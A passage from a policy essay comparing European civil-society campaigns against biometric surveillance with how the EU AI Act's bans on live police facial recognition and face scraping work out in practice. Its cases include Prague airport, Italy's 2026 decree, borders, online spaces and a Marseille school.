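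Live use can grow quickly, as it did in London, which is outside the EU and not covered by the AI Act. Police in Croydon ran a six-month pilot with cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The police then planned to extend the cameras to Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. The British government announced a law and an independent watchdog only on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That order of events supports EDRi's fear of expansion, but it can't show how police would behave under the Act's limits, for which Prague is a better test.

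### A year's permit at Prague airport

Czech police used live facial recognition at Václav Havel Airport from 2018, comparing passengers with a database of wanted and missing people. Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), a Czech member of EDRi, objected in 2021 that no Czech law gave the police the explicit permission they needed, and complained to the data protection authority. The authority's inspection took almost four years and confirmed a breach, but the cameras stayed on during that time. The police switched the system off in August 2025, six months after the AI Act's ban took effect, and EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* credits the Act with the shutdown.

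This is good evidence for an explicit prohibition. A specific ban stopped the cameras, though slowly, after years of argument over the general data protection rules had failed to.

The cameras were without a legal basis only briefly. In an article published by EDRi (2024), IuRe had warned that the interior ministry's bill would let a court authorise searches for whole categories of people, so almost anyone could end up on the watchlist. In December 2025 the system's administrator asked the High Court in Prague for permission under the new Czech rules, and the court granted it that month. *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* (danovky.cz) calls this the first practical application of the Act's Article 5.

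The request used all three exceptions, covering suspects in serious crimes, missing people, victims, threats to life and terrorist attacks. The court found a strong public interest in identifying such people at a busy airport. It held that ordinary recordings, border checks and extra security could not identify them as quickly or accurately. It also gave weight to the fact that the system is isolated from other networks, that a human reviews every match, and that the cameras cover busy points but not shops or rest areas. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reported in February that the permit may last up to 12 months. The system was still off at the time, and the police were preparing to restart it.

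The permit includes parts of the public arrival and departure halls. Pitterlingová explains in *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* that even there, the court regarded the system as targeted and not as mass surveillance of everyone. EDRi's many-to-many argument leads to the opposite conclusion, and it says the Italian data protection authority had also found that scanning in public spaces can never be targeted. Like the Commission, the court seems to have judged the system by whom the police were looking for.

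A standing permit is also hard to reconcile with the example that makes the exceptions attractive. Gikay defended narrow uses that police would have to justify, but under this permit one decision can cover a year of scanning for everyone in a police database. The Act's limits have still had some effect, since the permit is temporary and confined to one airport. Speaking to a Czech news site, IuRe's Jan Vobořil predicted that the rules would very likely spread to other public spaces.

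### Italy after the moratorium

Because the exceptions need national laws, EDRi expected the dispute to move to the member states after 2024. It hoped that Germany and Austria would ban live police use completely, as the Act allows. Italy had also looked promising. The signatories of the May 2022 letter had praised it for introducing Europe's first moratorium on public facial recognition.

By July 2026 the Italian government was preparing a decree on police use. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU did not want AI to monitor where people go every day in public spaces and called this "a clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The government replied that it would respect the AI Act. After a dispute between two governing parties, the cabinet approved a version with more safeguards, including checks by both prosecutors and judges and no permanent biometric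 archive. This became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. In *Italy's AI framework*, Fragala expected it to be in force by the end of that month. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reported on 1 October that live use had begun.

The Italian rules appear stricter than the Act on one point. According to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026), police may use facial recognition after a crime only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, not to search a huge image archive for a suspect. That would rule out the kind of search that led French police to Mr H.

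## What the campaign counted as a public space

The AI Act's ban on live police identification applies only in publicly accessible spaces, even in a country that uses none of the exceptions. How much the ban protects people therefore depends on which places count as publicly accessible.

Jakubowska and Naranjo defined public space broadly in May 2020. They started from the description by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, of a public space as one "open and accessible to all peoples", regardless of gender, race, ethnicity, age or socio-economic level. They counted streets, parks and hospitals, as well as privately owned places that the public can enter, such as shopping centres, stadiums and public transport. They also included online spaces, because these have become important for civic debate and democracy.

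A stadium does not fit UNESCO's wording well, since the ticket price keeps some people out. The examples make more sense if the test is whether people need a place to take part in public life, regardless of who owns it or whether they pay to enter. EDRi never stated this test, but its reasoning suggests it. Jakubowska and Naranjo left phone unlocking out of their paper because it does not affect anyone's ability to enjoy public spaces. In 2022 EDRi and six other groups wanted the Act to cover any place that anyone can in theory enter, even by paying, specifically including places that people have to use to reach public services.

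The campaign's definition is hardest to apply to schools and border posts, which, unlike most other places people need for public life, are not open to everyone.

### What the AI Act's definition covers

Article 3(44) of the Act covers any publicly or privately owned physical space that is "accessible to an undetermined number of natural persons", regardless of conditions of entry or limits on capacity. Recital 19 adds examples. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give the current official interpretation.

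| | Campaign's position | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Tickets, age limits, registration | Irrelevant if anyone can in theory enter | Irrelevant if an undetermined number of people can enter |
| Workplaces | Not mentioned in the definition | Excluded if only staff and service providers may enter; an office without entry controls may count |
| Online spaces | Included | Excluded |
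| Prisons | Not mentioned in the definition | Excluded |
| Border control | Included | Excluded |

In its 2024 guide, EDRi supported the general breadth of the Act's definition but "strongly" opposed the exclusion of borders and migration detention centres.

The Commission wants authorities to decide case by case. An unlocked gate does not normally make a fenced group of houses public, but a park inside such an estate is public during the hours when anyone may enter. A sign restricting access is evidence that a space is not public, although the Future of Privacy Forum understands the guidelines to mean that a sign alone is not enough to avoid the ban. Some buildings have both public and non-public areas, and Recital 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a hallway in a private block of flats that patients have to use to reach a doctor's office.

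A shopping mall clearly counts as a public space. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the ban with an example of police installing mobile facial recognition cameras in a mall to find wanted people. EDRi would also call the mall a public space, and would extend the ban to the mall's owner.

A ticketed stadium is public under both definitions too. The European Commission's examples include a concert venue with an entrance fee and a trade fair for people over 50. The ban does not cover every camera in such a place. Cameras above the stands can identify anyone in view, but a fan who steps up to a camera at the turnstile is using access control, which the Commission does not regard as remote. EDRi made much the same distinction with its airport kiosk example.

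The definition is less satisfactory for workplaces. A shop assistant is in a public space on the shop floor but not in a stockroom reserved for staff. This is consistent with a test based on whether a place is open to the public, but employees can hardly refuse a camera that their employer wants. EDRi recognised in 2023 that unequal power at work can make even biometric verification unacceptable, but it did not add workplaces to its list of public spaces.

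### Borders and migration detention

The exclusion of prisons and border control appeared in the Council's position of December 2022. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the member states also wanted border, immigration and asylum authorities to be able to use these systems on people who refuse to identify themselves during a check or cannot prove who they are. Recital 19 gives no reason for the exclusion, but the most likely one is that border guards are already allowed to identify everyone who crosses, so travellers have no anonymity to lose.

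This point is fair for the passport desk, where each traveller hands over a document, but weaker for ceiling cameras that could compare everyone in the queue with a list of criminal suspects.

In its 2023 guide, EDRi objected to the imbalance of power between migrants and the authorities, and to governments treating migration as a crime. It warned that in these conditions even fingerprint scanners and mobile facial recognition, which are not remote, can lead to racial profiling. Someone asking for asylum can't avoid the border authorities the way a commuter might avoid a station's cameras by taking a bus, and she is in a poor position to complain when the same state will decide whether she may stay. The exclusion therefore removes the ban from a place where people are especially unlikely to resist misuse.

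At an airport, the European Commission regards the common areas as public and excludes only the area where officials check passports and identity cards. The ban protects a passenger in the check-in hall but not in the passport queue, even if the same system is comparing her with the same watchlist. The guidelines do not discuss departure gates, but the ban should protect her there too, because a ticket and a completed passport check are only conditions of entry. Under the campaign's definition, all of these areas are public spaces.

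The Commission treats land borders in a similar way, excluding the crossing point but normally counting the street leading to it, or a nearby forest, as public. This meets part of the campaigners' demands. Refugees International had warned against using the technology to "scan border areas as deterrence", as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*. A joint civil society statement called for a ban that included border areas and the surroundings of migration detention facilities. Its detailed demands appear in the *Annex* from KOK, a German network against human trafficking. On the Commission's reading, the ban would normally already cover police who scan faces in a border forest to find a criminal suspect, and the same should be true of the street outside a detention centre.

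Protection outside the crossing point is still uncertain. "Border control" is an activity, not a place, so a government could argue that the term covers any camera watching for people who are about to cross. The ban also applies only to law enforcement, so it may not bind guards who scan people to enforce immigration rules rather than to investigate a crime. Deleting the exclusion for borders would not change that. These questions will probably come up, since Sweden has already tested facial recognition at some of its borders, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*.

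Recital 19 mentions prisons but not migration detention centres, although EDRi read the Act as excluding both. Even if the legislators had deleted the sentence on prisons, a locked detention centre would not be accessible to an undetermined number of people, or open to all in UNESCO's sense. EDRi's underlying objection is to the authorities' power over people who cannot leave. That objection is serious, but widening the definition of public space is an awkward way to address it.

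### Online spaces

Software that looks for a face on a social media site checks every face in the photographs and videos that users have posted. The many-to-many argument applies here as it does in a station, and the pictures may also be years old.

In 2023 EDRi proposed an amendment that would have banned the sale of any remote identification system usable online or in a place open to the public. It treated "generalised scanning" of a website as equivalent to a camera that can capture several people at once. The 2022 joint paper noted that the EU's data protection authorities had also called for the ban to cover online spaces. The legislators refused, and Recital 19 excludes online spaces because they are not physical. This restates the definition without explaining why scanning them would be less harmful.

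EDRi's proposal did not specify whether an online space meant only pages that anyone can view, or also closed groups and private chats. A chat between friends should not count under the proposal's own test, which was whether anyone can in theory enter.

A livestream of a march involves both a physical and an online space. EDRi and its partners defined the location in their joint paper as the place where the system captures people's biometric data. The marchers are in a street, so police who run live facial recognition on the stream should come under the ban even if they are watching on a social media site. The Act does not expressly address this case, but this also seems the better reading of the Act.

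Article 5(1)(e) of the Act separately prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, or automated collection, of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Clearview AI is the obvious example. The European Commission does not name it but describes a very similar company that collects faces from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, sometimes with names attached, and lets users upload a photograph to find a match.

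This ban binds companies as well as the police, and has no exception for serious crimes. In both respects it is stricter than the ban on live identification. But it prohibits building the database and not searching it, and the guidelines leave a good deal uncovered:

- Databases from before February 2025 fall outside the ban if nobody expands them by untargeted AI scraping. Data protection law still applies to them.
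- Scraping is "targeted", and so permitted by this article, if the tool collects only images of specific people or a predefined group. An operator can't get round the ban by working through one group after another until the result is the same.
- The ban does not cover voice samples or other biometric data apart from faces. EDRi's version would have covered them.
- It does not apply to databases that nobody uses to recognise people, such as collections of faces for training AI models.

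The Commission also considers a tool targeted if it takes one person's picture and searches the internet for matches. This is probably the most important omission, and it comes from the old disagreement with EDRi about the word "targeted".

Police were already interested in such tools in 2020, when Jakubowska and Naranjo objected to SPIRIT, an EU-funded research project that involved five law enforcement bodies from Greece, the UK, Serbia and Poland. The project aimed to use face matching to connect information from social media for criminal investigations, with trials planned for 2020 and 2021. The scraping ban would probably not stop a tool like this if it collected only pictures of particular suspects.

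Data protection law fills some of these gaps. The Commission holds that posting a picture of oneself is not consent to its inclusion in a facial recognition database, and that untargeted scraping of faces cannot have a legal basis under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. An old database built this way is therefore probably unlawful, but a regulator still has to find it and act.

### The school in Marseille

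The Ampère high school is an unusual example of what the campaign counted as a public space. A regional authority planned to use facial recognition at the entrance to let pupils in faster, help guards spot identity theft and keep out unauthorised people, which meant most of the public. Jakubowska and Naranjo accepted that controlling entry was a legitimate aim, but still called the school "not only a public space, but an essential one".

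The AI Act's ban on live identification would almost certainly not cover the trial. A school that admits only its pupils and staff is probably not publicly accessible, because it resembles a workplace with entry controls. If pupils step up to a camera to be let in, the system is not remote. The regional authority was also using it to control entry, which is not law enforcement.

Calling the school a public space does not explain EDRi's verdict either. EDRi accepted a kiosk that scans one enrolled traveller at a time in an airport, which is a public space by the campaign's definition. It rejected a similar use of the technology in the school, which is less open to the public.

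Jakubowska and Naranjo also relied on scale, warning that systems like this could process the data of millions of young people every day if schools across Europe adopted them. The trial itself involved only two schools, the other one in Nice. The possible spread is a reason to worry about the precedent, but scale cannot be what makes the trial mass surveillance, because people unlock phones with their faces on an enormous scale and EDRi did not object to that.

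That leaves the pupils' inability to refuse. They had to attend, and the authority asking for their consent had power over them. Jakubowska and Naranjo gave the example of a Polish school that used biometrics to hand out lunches. Pupils could opt out, but those who did had to wait until their 600 schoolmates had been served. The argument that identity badges would have been enough in Marseille is also sound, but it concerns necessity and would apply to any entrance.

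Another civil society text, AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter ban biometric surveillance*, covers such places better because it called for a ban on surveillance both in publicly accessible spaces and in spaces that people cannot avoid. With that addition, campaigners could object to cameras in a school, a passport queue or a detention centre without calling any of them public. They could also object to cameras in workplaces behind badge-controlled doors, which both EDRi's list of public spaces and the AI Act's definition leave out.
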